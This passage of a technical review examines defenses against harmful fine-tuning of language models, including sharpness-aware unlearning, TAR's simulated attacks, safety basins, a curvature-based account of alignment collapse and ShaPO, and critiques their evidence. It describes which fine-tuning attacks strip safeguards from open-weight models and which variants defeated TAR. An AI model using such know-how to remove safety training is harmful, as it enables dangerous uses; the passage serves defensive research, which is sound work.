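The smallest radius made little difference, and the paper describes 0.01 as the best balance. Both forget-set scores were zero before the attack at every radius, so the results don't support the paper's claim that a radius of 0.1 prevents the model from forgetting effectively. At 0.1, the knowledge the model was supposed to keep fell by about a third. Verbatim recall after relearning was also lowest at that radius, though general damage to the model could account for that.

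### Why a larger radius can't match a longer attack

Lengthening the simulated step to match a longer attack makes its direction less reliable, because that direction comes from a linear approximation of the loss. Suppose the loss has a slope of 1 and a curvature of 100 along the gradient. A step of 0.01 raises the loss by 0.01 because of the slope and 0.005 because of the curvature. For a step of 1, the quadratic approximation gives 1 and 50. At that distance, the starting gradient is of very little use for finding the direction that raises the loss most.

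Even an exact solution to the worst-case problem wouldn't make a very large radius work. If the radius is larger than the distance between the original weights and the unlearned ones, it includes the original model, which still has the dangerous knowledge. The worst-case forget loss is then at least as high as the original model's. The only way to avoid this is to move the weights further from the original, which risks damaging the model's other abilities. The same argument applies to safety alignment, where the original is the unaligned model.

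A large radius also includes a huge number of displacements that no fine-tuning run would produce, many of which would make the model useless for any purpose. A defender who trains against all of them gives up ordinary performance to stop attacks that nobody would make.

### TAR: simulating the path of an attack

An alternative is to simulate the path an attacker would actually follow. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, do this with a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). They start with an ordinary safeguard on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model from 2024, and then train it against simulated attacks for 750 rounds. For hazardous biology, each round goes as follows:

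1. Choose one of six attacks, which differ in their data and learning rate.
2. Fine-tune all the weights with AdamW for 64 steps, as the attacker would.
3. At intervals along the way, for example every four steps, compute the gradient of a tamper-resistance loss on held-out biology text.
4. Return to the weights from before the attack and update them with the average of those gradients, plus a gradient that preserves general abilities.

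With $\delta_a(w)$ for the displacement that attack $a$ produces from weights $w$, the objective is

$$\min_w\;\lambda_{TR}\,\mathbb{E}_a\!\left[\ell_{TR}\big(w+\delta_a(w)\big)\right]+\lambda_r\,\ell_r(w)$$

Here $\ell_{TR}$ is the tamper-resistance loss. The retain loss $\ell_r$ combines ordinary prediction loss on harmless text with a penalty for changing the model's internal activations on that text.

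TAR models distance, changes of direction and the adaptive optimizer much more realistically than a single step does. But in the last step of each round, Tamirisa and colleagues use the second-order shortcut again, now across as many as 64 attack steps. They take gradients at the attacked weights and apply them to the original weights as if $\delta_a(w)$ were constant.

TAR also differs from Booster in using held-out text to measure how much of an attacker's gain carries over to text not used for the step. Booster computes both of its harmful gradients on the same batch, so it measures the gain on the examples used for the step.

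The choice of $\ell_{TR}$ strongly affects how much of the simulated attack fails. Tamirisa and colleagues maximize the entropy of the model's predictions, which means training it to spread probability evenly over all possible next tokens. With this loss, the simulated attack eventually failed at every step. They chose it after trying to maximize the attacker's prediction loss, which rose sharply for the first few steps of the attack but stayed low later on.

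That comparison is the clearest evidence of how one-step defenses can fail. A model can learn to block only the start of an attack, and a defender who simulates a single step would wrongly conclude that the defense had fully succeeded.

### What the longer simulation costs

If TAR computes the tamper-resistance loss every four steps of a 64-step attack, each round takes 81 gradients: 64 for the attack, 16 for that loss and one for general abilities. Booster takes three gradients per update. Running a separate attack for every length from 1 to 64 steps would take 2,080 attack steps per round. TAR avoids this by measuring the loss at several points along one attack, although those measurements aren't independent. Tamirisa and colleagues trained on eight 80 GB graphics cards and had to move part of the optimizer's memory off the cards during each simulated attack.

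Accuracy on general knowledge outside the protected subject also fell, by an average of 10.6 points across models protected in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. For biology it fell from 67.3% to 54.7%. The initial safeguard alone had lowered it to 59.7%, so the simulated attacks don't account for the whole drop.

The gentler setting of $\lambda_{TR} = 1$ seems to offer a better tradeoff than $\lambda_{TR} = 4$. General accuracy ended at 62.5% instead of 54.7%, but accuracy on the hazardous biology questions after an attack averaged 39.9% instead of 35.2%, where lower is better and guessing gives 25%.

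### Do longer simulations protect better?

Tamirisa and colleagues trained versions of TAR with simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then attacked each one for 1,000 steps. Longer simulations kept the attacker's loss higher and delayed its fall. In another 1,000-step attack on the 64-step version, the loss never dropped below 7, whereas the protection from an ordinary unlearning method failed in under 20 steps. So a simulation can be shorter than the attack and still be useful, at least when the attack resembles one from training.

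How closely a training attack resembles the real one may matter more than how long it is. In one attack, the attacker trains on harmless text before biology, so the biology training starts from different weights. This attack raised accuracy on hazardous biology to 58.7% against a version of TAR that hadn't trained on this pattern. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step version to the training attacks, the full 500-step attack reached only 29.7%. TAR remained vulnerable to some LoRA attacks and to unfamiliar learning rates.

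None of these results compares a simulated attack of 64 steps with one of a single step. The shortest simulation in the experiment had eight steps, and TAR differs from Booster in its loss, data and optimizer as well as in the length of the attack. The collapse that Huang and colleagues saw with a TAR-like term doesn't settle the question, because they maximized prediction loss instead of entropy.

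SAM's single step protected well against relearning on 20 biology samples, but the biology attacks lasted at most 60 steps, and simulating more attack steps in training should help most against longer attacks. A fairer test would be to train one model with TAR using one-step simulated attacks and another using 64-step attacks, with the same entropy loss and total computation, and then attack both for a thousand steps or more.

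## Flat minima and forgetting under benign fine-tuning

Most customers who fine-tune a model don't want to break its safeguards. They train it on medical notes or support emails, and any damage to its refusals is a side effect. This is a form of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on something new loses part of what it had learned before. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) suggests brittle safety training as one possible reason why benign fine-tuning can weaken a model's guardrails. If refusing is a learned ability like any other, methods that reduce forgetting in general might also preserve refusals. One candidate is to train the model into a flat minimum.

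### The forgetting bound

Let $w_1$ be a minimum of the old loss $L_1$, which for a safety-trained model is the alignment loss. Further training on something else moves the weights to $w_2$, a displacement of $d=w_2-w_1$. Forgetting is the resulting rise in the old loss, $F=L_1(w_2)-L_1(w_1)$. At a minimum, only the curvature term of the Taylor expansion is left:

$$F\approx\tfrac12\,d^\top H d\;\le\;\tfrac12\,\lambda_{\max}\,\|d\|^2$$

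Here $H$ is the Hessian of the old loss at $w_1$, and the inequality holds because no direction has curvature above $\lambda_{\max}$. The argument comes from *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020), and *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) gives the derivation.

Halving the top curvature halves the bound, and halving the distance divides it by four. The 2020 paper warns that controlling the curvature but not the distance may not reduce forgetting at all. In its experiments, which varied dropout, learning rate and batch size on two common benchmarks, the settings that led to wider minima also led to less forgetting. Wide minima for the *new* task helped too, partly because they affect how far the weights move.

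The bound needs some care when the old ability is refusal. It assumes that the model is at a minimum of the alignment loss, which may not be true if the provider trained for helpfulness after safety training. The change in loss then includes a slope term $g^\top d$, which outweighs the curvature term for small weight changes. The bound also applies to the loss, and the Vaccine experiments showed that refusals don't track the loss closely.

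### SAM and catastrophic forgetting

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) applied the argument to language models in *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning*. They trained Llama2-7B on the Alpaca instruction data, then on a second dataset either with or without SAM. The table gives average accuracy over four groups of tests covering knowledge, reasoning, reading comprehension and exam questions. The average was 51.9 after training on Alpaca alone.

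| Second dataset | No SAM, 2 passes | No SAM, 1 pass | SAM, 1 pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT (conversations) | 45.8 | 45.4 | 51.6 |
| Open-Platypus (logical reasoning) | 45.2 | 45.1 | 52.2 |
| MetaMathQA (mathematics) | 45.1 | 45.7 | 48.9 |

One pass with SAM takes about as much compute as two passes without it, so the main comparison is between these two. The middle column shows that the extra pass does not cause the forgetting. SAM also prevented forgetting on Llama2-13B, where fine-tuning on Open-Platypus lowered the average score from 61.5 to 52.2 without SAM and left it at 62.0 with SAM. TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, showed no measurable forgetting with or without SAM.

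These effects are large, but they probably don't come from the curvature in the bound. The bound uses the Hessian of the old loss at the old minimum, and the first stage had fixed both without SAM. In the second stage, SAM flattens the loss on the new data. It can reduce forgetting of the old tasks only by changing the length or direction of the weights' displacement, and Li and colleagues don't report how far the weights moved. They recommend a radius of 2, 200 times the radius that worked best for sharpness-aware unlearning. At that distance, the second gradient may carry little information about local sharpness.

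SAM may simply have made the model learn less. To check this, Li and colleagues measured performance "in the fine-tuning domain" after fine-tuning on Open-Platypus and found that SAM did not reduce it. But they used only HellaSwag, which tests commonsense, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Neither is a good test of what a model learns from Open-Platypus. They report no mathematics score for MetaMathQA, where SAM helped least.

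Their evidence linking flatness to forgetting is weaker still. They compared three models: one trained on Alpaca, one trained further on Open-Platypus, and one trained further on a Wikipedia simplification dataset. MMLU accuracy was 40.5%, 33.5% and 23.3% respectively, the last below chance. All three sharpness measures rose as accuracy fell, though average curvature rose by less than 2% from the first model to the last. Testing the bound would require measuring sharpness before the second stage, to see whether it predicts the forgetting that follows. They measured it afterwards, on a plane through two random directions. Three models are also too few to establish a correlation.

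Some of the reported forgetting may not be lost knowledge. On one test of which noun a pronoun refers to, all six Llama2-7B runs without SAM scored exactly 50.00, which suggests that the model had started giving the same answer every time. This would still be bad for safety, since refusing is partly a habit about how to begin an answer.

Li and colleagues did not test for refusals or harmful answers, and their closest measure of safety was TruthfulQA. Their experiment couldn't have shown a loss of safety, because they started from the base version of Llama 2, which has had no safety alignment, and added only Alpaca data. The result is evidence about general knowledge in models that are now several generations old, although people sometimes treat it as evidence about safeguards.

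The more recent *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) moves the sharpness-aware step into pretraining. This is closer to what the bound requires, because the model is then in a flat region of the loss before anyone fine-tunes it.

### Are safety tasks sharper?

*Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) trained language models on one task and then another. It measured sharpness after the first task, before training on the second, by estimating the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian from 50 training examples. Two of its three safety tasks, BBQ and ToxiGenQA, ended in markedly sharper minima than the capability tasks. Tasks with wider minima were forgotten less, and a linear fit accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting.

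This is the best direct support for applying the forgetting argument to safety. It would explain why models lose safety training more easily than other abilities, and the paper suggests that steering safety training towards wider minima may help. But the tasks differ in many ways besides sharpness. BBQ and ToxiGenQA are also question-answering tests about social bias and toxic language, so a model that forgets how to answer them hasn't necessarily started to comply with dangerous requests. To show that sharpness causes the forgetting, one would have to flatten the minimum for a single task, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the model forgets that task more slowly.

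### Basins and what they guarantee

Other work measures how far the weights can move before an ability fails. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, found that randomly perturbed models stay as safe as the original within a local region, which they call a safety basin, and abruptly lose their safety outside it. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, extended this to other abilities. They moved the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model along random directions and tracked general knowledge, mathematics, coding, and safety on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests.

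Each ability stayed nearly constant up to some distance and then collapsed. The basin for general knowledge always contained the others. The safety basin was about as large as the general one in Llama and Qwen but much smaller in Mistral. Chen and colleagues therefore expect Mistral to lose its safety more easily when fine-tuned on new data.

They define the size of a basin with Gaussian noise. Write $J(w)$ for the score on some benchmark, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 with higher values better. A model has a $\sigma$-basin on that benchmark if

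$$J(w)-\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[J(w+\delta)\big]\le\tau$$

for a small tolerance $\tau$. In words, adding noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight hardly lowers the score. This is average flatness, measured on a benchmark rather than a loss.

A result from randomized smoothing then turns average flatness into a guarantee that covers every direction. Let $\bar J(w)$ be the average score under the noise. If fine-tuning moves the weights by $d$, the average score can change by at most

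$$\left|\bar J(w+d)-\bar J(w)\right|\le\frac{\|d\|}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}$$

and a tighter version gives

$$\bar J(w+d)\ge\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(\bar J(w)\big)-\frac{\|d\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The network can be as jagged as it likes, because averaging over the noise smooths the score. Unlike the forgetting bound, these results need no minimum and no quadratic approximation. They also hold for harmful fine-tuning, which makes them sound like exactly what a defender wants.

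These guarantees weaken quickly as the weights move. Chen and colleagues estimate that Qwen2.5-7B has a safety basin with $\sigma=0.003$. If the average safety score before fine-tuning is 0.9, the tighter formula guarantees a score of 0.61 after a displacement of 0.003, 0.24 after 0.006 and 0.02 after 0.01. A single Adam step on all the weights can move them about 0.84, where the guarantee is effectively zero.

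The guarantee is so weak because the model has so many weights. Noise with $\sigma=0.003$ on 7 billion weights moves the model a total distance of about 250, and the model stays safe. But the noise spreads that distance over billions of directions, so the model moves only about 0.003 along any one of them. A guarantee that has to hold in the worst direction can't cover a distance much larger than that.

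A second limitation matters when the weights are public. The formulas apply to a model with noise added to its weights *after* fine-tuning. A provider serving the model could add this noise, but an attacker who has the weights can leave it out, and the guarantee doesn't cover the model without it.

### Making the basin larger

Chen and colleagues report that the basins are easy to enlarge about fivefold, which they attribute to the models' many spare parameters. They add Gaussian noise to the weights during training, much like the randomized smoothing that Fan and colleagues tried for unlearning. They demonstrated the method on a GPT-2 model with 127 million parameters, which they then fine-tuned on Alpaca.

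Making $\sigma$ five times larger also makes the guaranteed distance five times larger. In the example above, $\sigma$ would rise to 0.015, and the guaranteed score at a displacement of 0.01 would rise from 0.02 to 0.73. At a displacement of 0.84, the guaranteed score would still be zero. Raising it to 0.5 would require a $\sigma$ of about 0.66, which is far larger than typical weights in a language model, so the noise would destroy the model.

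Chen and colleagues conclude that larger basins should preserve abilities under benign fine-tuning, reduce the damage from harmful fine-tuning and make jailbreaks harder. The safety predictions remain untested, because GPT-2 has no refusal training and Alpaca is ordinary instruction data, so the fine-tuning run tests neither the retention of safeguards nor resistance to an attack. A larger basin could easily help in practice well beyond what the formulas guarantee, since customers' fine-tuning doesn't usually move the weights in the worst direction. Testing this would require enlarging the basin of a safety-trained model and then fine-tuning it.

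Their measurements give some reason for caution even with harmless data. They compared the landscape along three fine-tuning directions for Qwen2.5-7B, rescaled to the same length as random noise. Along the direction to Qwen's official long-context version, which they call "benign" fine-tuning and took to be training on data similar to the original, safety held up about as well as under random noise. Along the Alpaca direction, which they call "normal" fine-tuning, the basin was narrower and its walls steeper. Tests with random noise therefore overstate how far an ordinary customer can fine-tune the model safely. Along the third direction, from ten steps of training on AdvBench, the basin almost vanished, but that model was also useless because it replied with phrases like "Sure, here is" and no actual answer.

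### Training settings and weight averaging

A provider can also reduce forgetting by keeping the weights close to where they started, which may be the easier half of the bound to control. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2021) notes that learning-rate decay, smaller batches and dropout keep the weights nearer the old optimum and reduce forgetting. ("Wide" refers to networks with more units per layer, whose weights also moved less.) By the same reasoning, part of the safety loss in benign fine-tuning may come from carelessly chosen settings that move the weights further than the task needs. Vaccine's tests hint at this, since a higher learning rate made the model more harmful without improving task accuracy.

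Wise-FT shortens the distance more directly, by averaging the original weights with the fine-tuned ones. An equal mix halves the distance and so cuts the bound to a quarter. When Li and colleagues applied Wise-FT after Open-Platypus, average accuracy was 51.0, compared with 45.2 for plain fine-tuning and 52.2 for SAM. Mixing in old training data, the other standard remedy, gave 48.1. Combining SAM and Wise-FT gave 52.0, no better than SAM alone. Li and colleagues describe the methods as complementary, but this result is also consistent with both working by limiting how far the weights move.

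A provider can average during training as well, with an exponential moving average (EMA):

$$\bar w_t=\beta\,\bar w_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,w_t$$

Block and Zhang (2025), in *EMA Without the Lag*, explain that practitioners use an exponential moving average (EMA) of a model's weights because small batches make output quality swing widely during fine-tuning, and averaging steadies it. But the average lags behind the current weights because it still includes old ones. The paper proposes a correction that removes this lag and speeds up training.

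The lag itself could help preserve safety. Suppose fine-tuning moves the weights steadily in one direction for 500 steps, with $\beta=0.99$ and the average starting at the aligned weights. The average ends up about 98 steps behind the current weights, having covered 80% of the distance, and the forgetting bound falls by roughly 35%. But the averaged model has also moved only 80% as far towards the customer's task. If task accuracy levels off early, as it often does, the trade is worthwhile. If it doesn't, stopping after 400 steps would achieve the same thing. Removing the lag would also remove this benefit, leaving only the steadier training.

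### Benign retention and resistance to attack

Even if flatness reduces forgetting under benign fine-tuning, it doesn't follow that a flat model resists an attacker. An experiment on benign data measures $\tfrac12 d^\top Hd$ for the displacements $d$ that benign data produces, and an attacker produces different ones.

In an invented example, a safety loss has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 0.01 in all the others. A benign fine-tuning run that moves the weights a total distance of 1, but only 0.01 along the steep direction, raises the loss by about 0.01, so the model looks very stable. A harmful run that covers the same distance but moves 0.5 along the steep direction raises the loss by about 12.5, more than a thousand times as much. Harmful training is likely to move the weights along steep directions like this one.

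Benign fine-tuning can still move the weights in directions that weaken safety. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that the gradients for safety and for the customer's task tend to conflict, and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) found that safety declines during benign fine-tuning as the weights drift towards "danger directions". *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that curvature can steer training into sensitive directions even when it starts at right angles to them. But the drift is incidental in benign training, so a method that only slows it may be enough.

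Benign fine-tuning and attacks also differ in what determines how far the weights move. A customer stops when the model does the task, so a provider who keeps the weights close to their starting values has solved much of the problem, whereas an attacker continues until the refusals are gone. A provider who runs the fine-tuning can limit the attacker's distance too, but once the weights are public, nothing in the forgetting bound limits $\|d\|$. The bound also omits the harmful loss, whose slope largely determines how quickly an attack makes progress.

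The Booster experiments on SST2 show that how well a model stays safe under benign fine-tuning can be a poor predictor of its resistance to harmful fine-tuning. Ordinary alignment, Vaccine and Booster were about equally safe after fine-tuning on clean data, but with 20% harmful data, Booster's harmful score was less than half that of either other method.

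## Sharp directions within a mostly flat safety loss

A safety loss that is flat under random noise can still be steep in a few directions. Fine-tuning can raise the loss considerably even if only a small part of the weight change lies along one of them.

Suppose a model has a billion weights, and its safety loss has a curvature of 1,000 in one direction and none in any other. Moving the weights a distance of 1 in a random direction raises the loss by about 0.0000005 on average. If a fine-tuning run moves them the same distance at an angle of 84 degrees to the sharp direction, the loss rises by about 5, ten million times as much. This happens even though the movement is almost at right angles to the sharp direction, because its component along that direction is still about 0.1.

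Attacks seem to move the weights in such directions. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that larger models tolerate random perturbations better, but that the loss remains sharp in the worst directions and adversarial fine-tuning moves the weights nearly along them. This isn't very surprising, since an attacker's data trains the model to comply with harmful requests. It is harder to explain why benign data would move the weights that way.

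### Why random updates should be harmless

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* starts from this puzzle. It measures safety by the log-probability that the model gives to ideal answers, and assumes that the model matches the ideal distribution exactly before fine-tuning. For a small displacement $d$, the loss of safety is then

$$\Delta u\approx\tfrac12\,d^\top F d$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, the average of $ss^\top$ over answers sampled from the model, with $s$ the gradient of an answer's log-probability. Its eigenvalues give the curvature of the safety loss, much as those of the Hessian do in the forgetting bound. The paper calls the span of the top $k$ eigenvectors the sensitive subspace.

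Its null model treats benign fine-tuning as a step of length $\eta$ in a random direction. With $n$ weights, the expected loss of safety is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta u]\approx\frac{\eta^2}{2n}\,\mathrm{tr}(F)$$

and the sensitive subspace receives about $k/n$ of the step's squared length. With 100 sensitive directions among 7 billion weights, that is one part in 70 million. Benign fine-tuning should therefore be almost perfectly safe.

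The paper's evidence that fine-tuning updates aren't random comes mostly from earlier experiments. Ordinary instruction data can weaken refusals within a few gradient steps. Wei, Huang and colleagues destroyed a model's safety by changing a particular 3% of its weights, while changing a random 3% had a negligible effect. These results rule out random updates, but they don't show how the updates reach the sensitive subspace. The simplest explanation is that the fine-tuning gradient points partly into that subspace from the first step, in which case the loss of safety grows with the square of training time.

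### The Alignment Instability Condition

The paper concentrates on a less obvious case, in which the gradient starts out harmless and turns. Write $g$ for the initial fine-tuning gradient, $K$ for the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss, and $P$ for projection onto the sensitive subspace. The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** A few directions carry nearly all the safety curvature. Each of the top $k$ eigenvalues is at least $\lambda$, and the rest add up to at most a small number $\varepsilon$.
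2. **Initial orthogonality.** The fine-tuning gradient starts nearly at right angles to those directions, so $\|Pg\|\le\varepsilon$.
3. **Curvature coupling.** The gradient turns towards them as the weights move, so $\|F^{1/2}PKg\|\ge\gamma$.

The law follows from treating training as a continuous movement against the gradient. Expanding the path for a short time $t$ gives

$$w(t)-w(0)=-t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}\,Kg+O(t^3)$$

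Orthogonality removes nearly all of the first term from the sensitive subspace, so movement there grows with $t^2$. The safety loss is quadratic in that movement, which gives

$$\Delta u\;\gtrsim\;\frac12\left(\frac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2=\frac{\gamma^2t^4}{8}$$

The result in the main text also contains a factor of $\lambda$, but the appendix proof ends without it, and $\gamma$ already includes the safety curvature.

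An invented example with two weights, $x$ and $y$, shows the bend. The fine-tuning loss is $x+0.2xy$, the safety loss is $50y^2$, and training starts at $x=y=0$. At first the gradient points entirely along $x$. As $x$ falls, the gradient gains a component along $y$, and after time $t$, $y\approx0.1t^2$. A comparison run with no bend has a constant gradient component of 0.1 along $y$.

| Time | Safety loss with the bend ($0.5t^4$) | Safety loss with direct overlap ($0.5t^2$) |
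|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 |

The bend does more damage later than early on, so the quartic law fits a model that seems stable for a while and then fails. The paper, however, uses the law to explain how rapidly safety collapses. If refusals disappear within the first few steps, direct overlap is the more natural explanation.

### How well the quartic law holds up

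The proof has a gap because it bounds the remaining terms only by a multiple of $t^3$. This is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small, so the lower bound can be negative in the early period the law is supposed to describe.

Changing the safety loss in the two-weight example to $50(y-0.1x^2)^2$ leaves the starting curvature the same, and all three parts of the condition still hold. But the curve where the safety loss is lowest now bends the same way as the training path, and at $t=2$ the safety loss is about 0.01 instead of 8. The sensitive direction has rotated during training. An appendix to the paper allows for rotation, but the law then holds only if the coupling is strong enough to outweigh it. The condition therefore makes a quartic collapse possible, but not "structurally inevitable", as the paper claims.

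The other assumptions are more ordinary. One is that the model matches an ideal answer distribution exactly. Real models don't, but a second appendix replaces this with a weaker assumption about the local shape of the safety loss. Another is that training is continuous and doesn't use an adaptive optimizer, whereas real training takes discrete steps and usually does use one. A more serious problem is that the paper never measures $\gamma$ in a language model, because the second-order calculation takes too much computation, so nobody yet knows how often the third part of the condition holds.

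The experiments test whether the Fisher matrix is low-rank and whether overlap with it is associated with harm. They don't test growth with the fourth power of time either. The paper estimated the Fisher matrix from 100 safe BeaverTails answers and found that the eigenvalues fall off sharply in every module. A matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so some of this structure was guaranteed. The steep decline among the largest eigenvalues is better evidence of low rank.

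The overlap score is the quadratic form $\Delta W^\top F\,\Delta W$, where $\Delta W$ is the finished weight change, flattened into a vector and compressed by a random projection. The paper fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, and another model rated their answers to 520 harmful prompts from 1 (harmless) to 5:

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
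|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries (SamSum) | 2.15 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, 100 random examples | 3.42 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 examples selected to weaken safety | 3.68 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

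With full fine-tuning, overlap scores were high for the bad-advice and openly harmful datasets and much lower for the benign ones. But the score failed to flag the selected Alpaca examples, and with LoRA it had no clear relationship to harm. It also doesn't explain Qwen's rating of 3.42 after training on GSM8K, which is nearly as bad as the ratings after training on bad advice. Two of the LoRA runs left Llama as safe as before, which counts against the paper's claim that some degradation is unavoidable.

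Even where the score works, it depends on the length of an update as well as its direction, and doubling the length quadruples the score. A dangerous dataset could therefore score highly just by moving the weights further. Dividing the score by the squared length would remove this effect. To test the quartic law, one could save checkpoints throughout a run and plot the logarithm of the safety loss against the logarithm of the number of steps. A slope near 4 would support the bend, and a slope near 2 would point to direct overlap.

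### The curvature of refusals before and after fine-tuning

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) look at where in the network the steep directions lie. They paired 100 harmful prompts with target refusals and, for each weight matrix, computed the gradient of each refusal's log-probability. They built an approximate Fisher matrix from those gradients and used its largest eigenvalue as the measure of sharpness. For comparison, they did the same with 100 science questions from SciQ.

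Refusals depend on fewer directions than science answers do. The leading eigenvalues accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals and 27% for science. In the second-to-last layer, the figures were 72% and 22%.

Additional safety training cut refusal curvature about 100-fold across most of the network. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised it 11.2-fold in one of the last layer's matrices, compared with 1.2-fold for science. Guo and colleagues conclude that benign fine-tuning "re-sharpens" the route from recognizing a harmful request to refusing it.

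This result is hard to interpret because the measure uses fixed refusals as targets, whereas a true Fisher matrix would use answers sampled from the model. The gradient of a target's log-probability shrinks as that target becomes more likely. Safety training could therefore lower the measured sharpness just by making refusals more likely, and fine-tuning could raise it by making them less likely. In that case, the 11-fold increase would result from the loss of refusals rather than cause it.

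Low curvature at the start didn't protect the models much. On Llama-3.1-8B, safety training with 10,000 examples reduced the attack success rate on harmful prompts to 0%, but fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples raised it to 59.6%. The same fine-tuning raised the rate from 6.2% to 75.4% in the standard model, which had no extra safety training, and from 0% to 85.7% in a version trained on 256 extra safety examples.

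Guo and colleagues don't measure how much of the fine-tuning update falls along the leading directions. Their appendix shows only that a large overlap would cause a large loss of safety. In their closest experiment, they chose the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled a harmful one. For the model with 10,000 safety examples, attack success was 54.6%, compared with 63.4% for random examples and 70.6% for another selection method. Benign data can evidently do damage without an obvious initial conflict, as the Alignment Instability Condition would predict. But examples whose gradients differ from one harmful gradient can still overlap with other sensitive directions.

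The recovery test is more convincing. After the 100-example run, training on 10 safety examples brought attack success back to 0%, and 50 were enough after a run on 5,000 examples. Ten examples can hardly teach a model what counts as harmful, so most of that knowledge must have survived. Starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" also lowered attack success without any training, from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model trained on 10,000 safety examples and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the one trained on 256.

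An apology makes refusal more likely even for harmless prompts, and Guo and colleagues don't report how often the recovered models refuse those. But the wording alone can't explain the effect, because the same phrase worked far better in the more heavily trained model. Quick recovery is also consistent with a safety loss that is steep in a few directions, since a short move along one of them can restore refusals as easily as it can remove them.

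They also copied the safe model's internal state after the final layer into the damaged model, which restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing over complying at the first token. They take this as evidence that the final layer causes the failure. But the model does almost no further computation between that state and the choice of the first token, so the copy would have worked wherever in the network the damage had occurred.

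### ShaPO: sharpness control for selected neurons

If safety depends on a few directions, a developer could flatten those and leave the rest alone. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, do this with a method called ShaPO. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the safer of two answers. With $S$ for the selected weights and $L$ for the preference loss, the objective is

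$$\min_w\;\max_{\|e_S\|\le\rho}\;L(w+e_S)$$

This is SAM with the perturbation confined to $S$. The update itself still changes all the weights.

To choose $S$, Yang and colleagues train a linear classifier to tell safe from unsafe answers using the model's final-layer activations. The classifier's weights define a direction $p$. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector $v_j$ to the activations, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires. ShaPO therefore treats neurons with larger $|v_j^\top p|$ as more important for safety and selects the top 1%.

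Perturbing fewer than 0.5% of the neurons, picked this way, accounted for over 80% of the worst-case rise in the preference loss. Perturbing the top 1% accounted for over 90%, and random sets of the same size accounted for far less. The result isn't circular, because the classifier doesn't use curvature to rank the neurons. However, when Yang and colleagues translated the classifier's direction into words for Llama-3.2-3B, they got mostly obscenities and insults, which suggests that the classifier may partly detect offensive language rather than only refusal.

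They compared ways of choosing the perturbed weights on Llama-3-8B. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers according to two automatic judges, first on prompts like the training data and then averaged over four other safety benchmarks.

| Weights perturbed | Familiar prompts, judge 1 | Familiar prompts, judge 2 | Other benchmarks, judge 1 | Other benchmarks, judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
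| None (plain DPO) | 26.6 | 14.4 | 28.8 | 16.9 |
| Random selection | 26.9 | 14.3 | 28.6 | 16.9 |
| All | 25.6 | 13.0 | 26.8 | 15.1 |
| Safety-critical selection | 27.3 | 13.9 | 26.3 | 14.1 |

On the other benchmarks, perturbing only the selected neurons gave the full benefit of perturbing everything, while perturbing the random selection gave almost none. This is good evidence that safety-relevant sharpness is concentrated, but weak evidence that perturbing selectively works better than perturbing everything uniformly, because the advantage is at most one point and reverses on familiar prompts.

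ShaPO's main results look far better, with 1.4% unsafe answers on the other benchmarks against 22.9% for DPO. Most of that gap apparently comes from a different base objective, since Dr.DPO, a DPO variant designed for unreliable preference data, scored 2.1% without sharpness control.

Yang and colleagues also estimate how far the selected weights can move before the loss crosses a safety threshold. This distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the largest curvature among those weights, which fell from 9.5 with Dr.DPO to 6.2 with ShaPO. At the same starting loss, the distance would be only 23% longer with ShaPO. The estimate also assumes that only the selected weights move, whereas an attacker can change any weight in the model.

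Yang and colleagues did not test ShaPO against a fine-tuning attack, in which someone trains the finished model further, so its tamper resistance is unknown. They tested prompts from other sources, which leave the weights unchanged, and preference data with up to 40% of the labels deliberately flipped, which corrupts the safety training itself.

### Flattening all directions equally

Of these methods, Gaussian noise treats directions most evenly and is most likely to miss a few steep ones. In the billion-weight example, noise with a total length of 1 would hardly influence training. Stronger noise would give a stronger signal, but to protect one steep direction, the developer would have to keep the model working under large disturbances in a billion directions.

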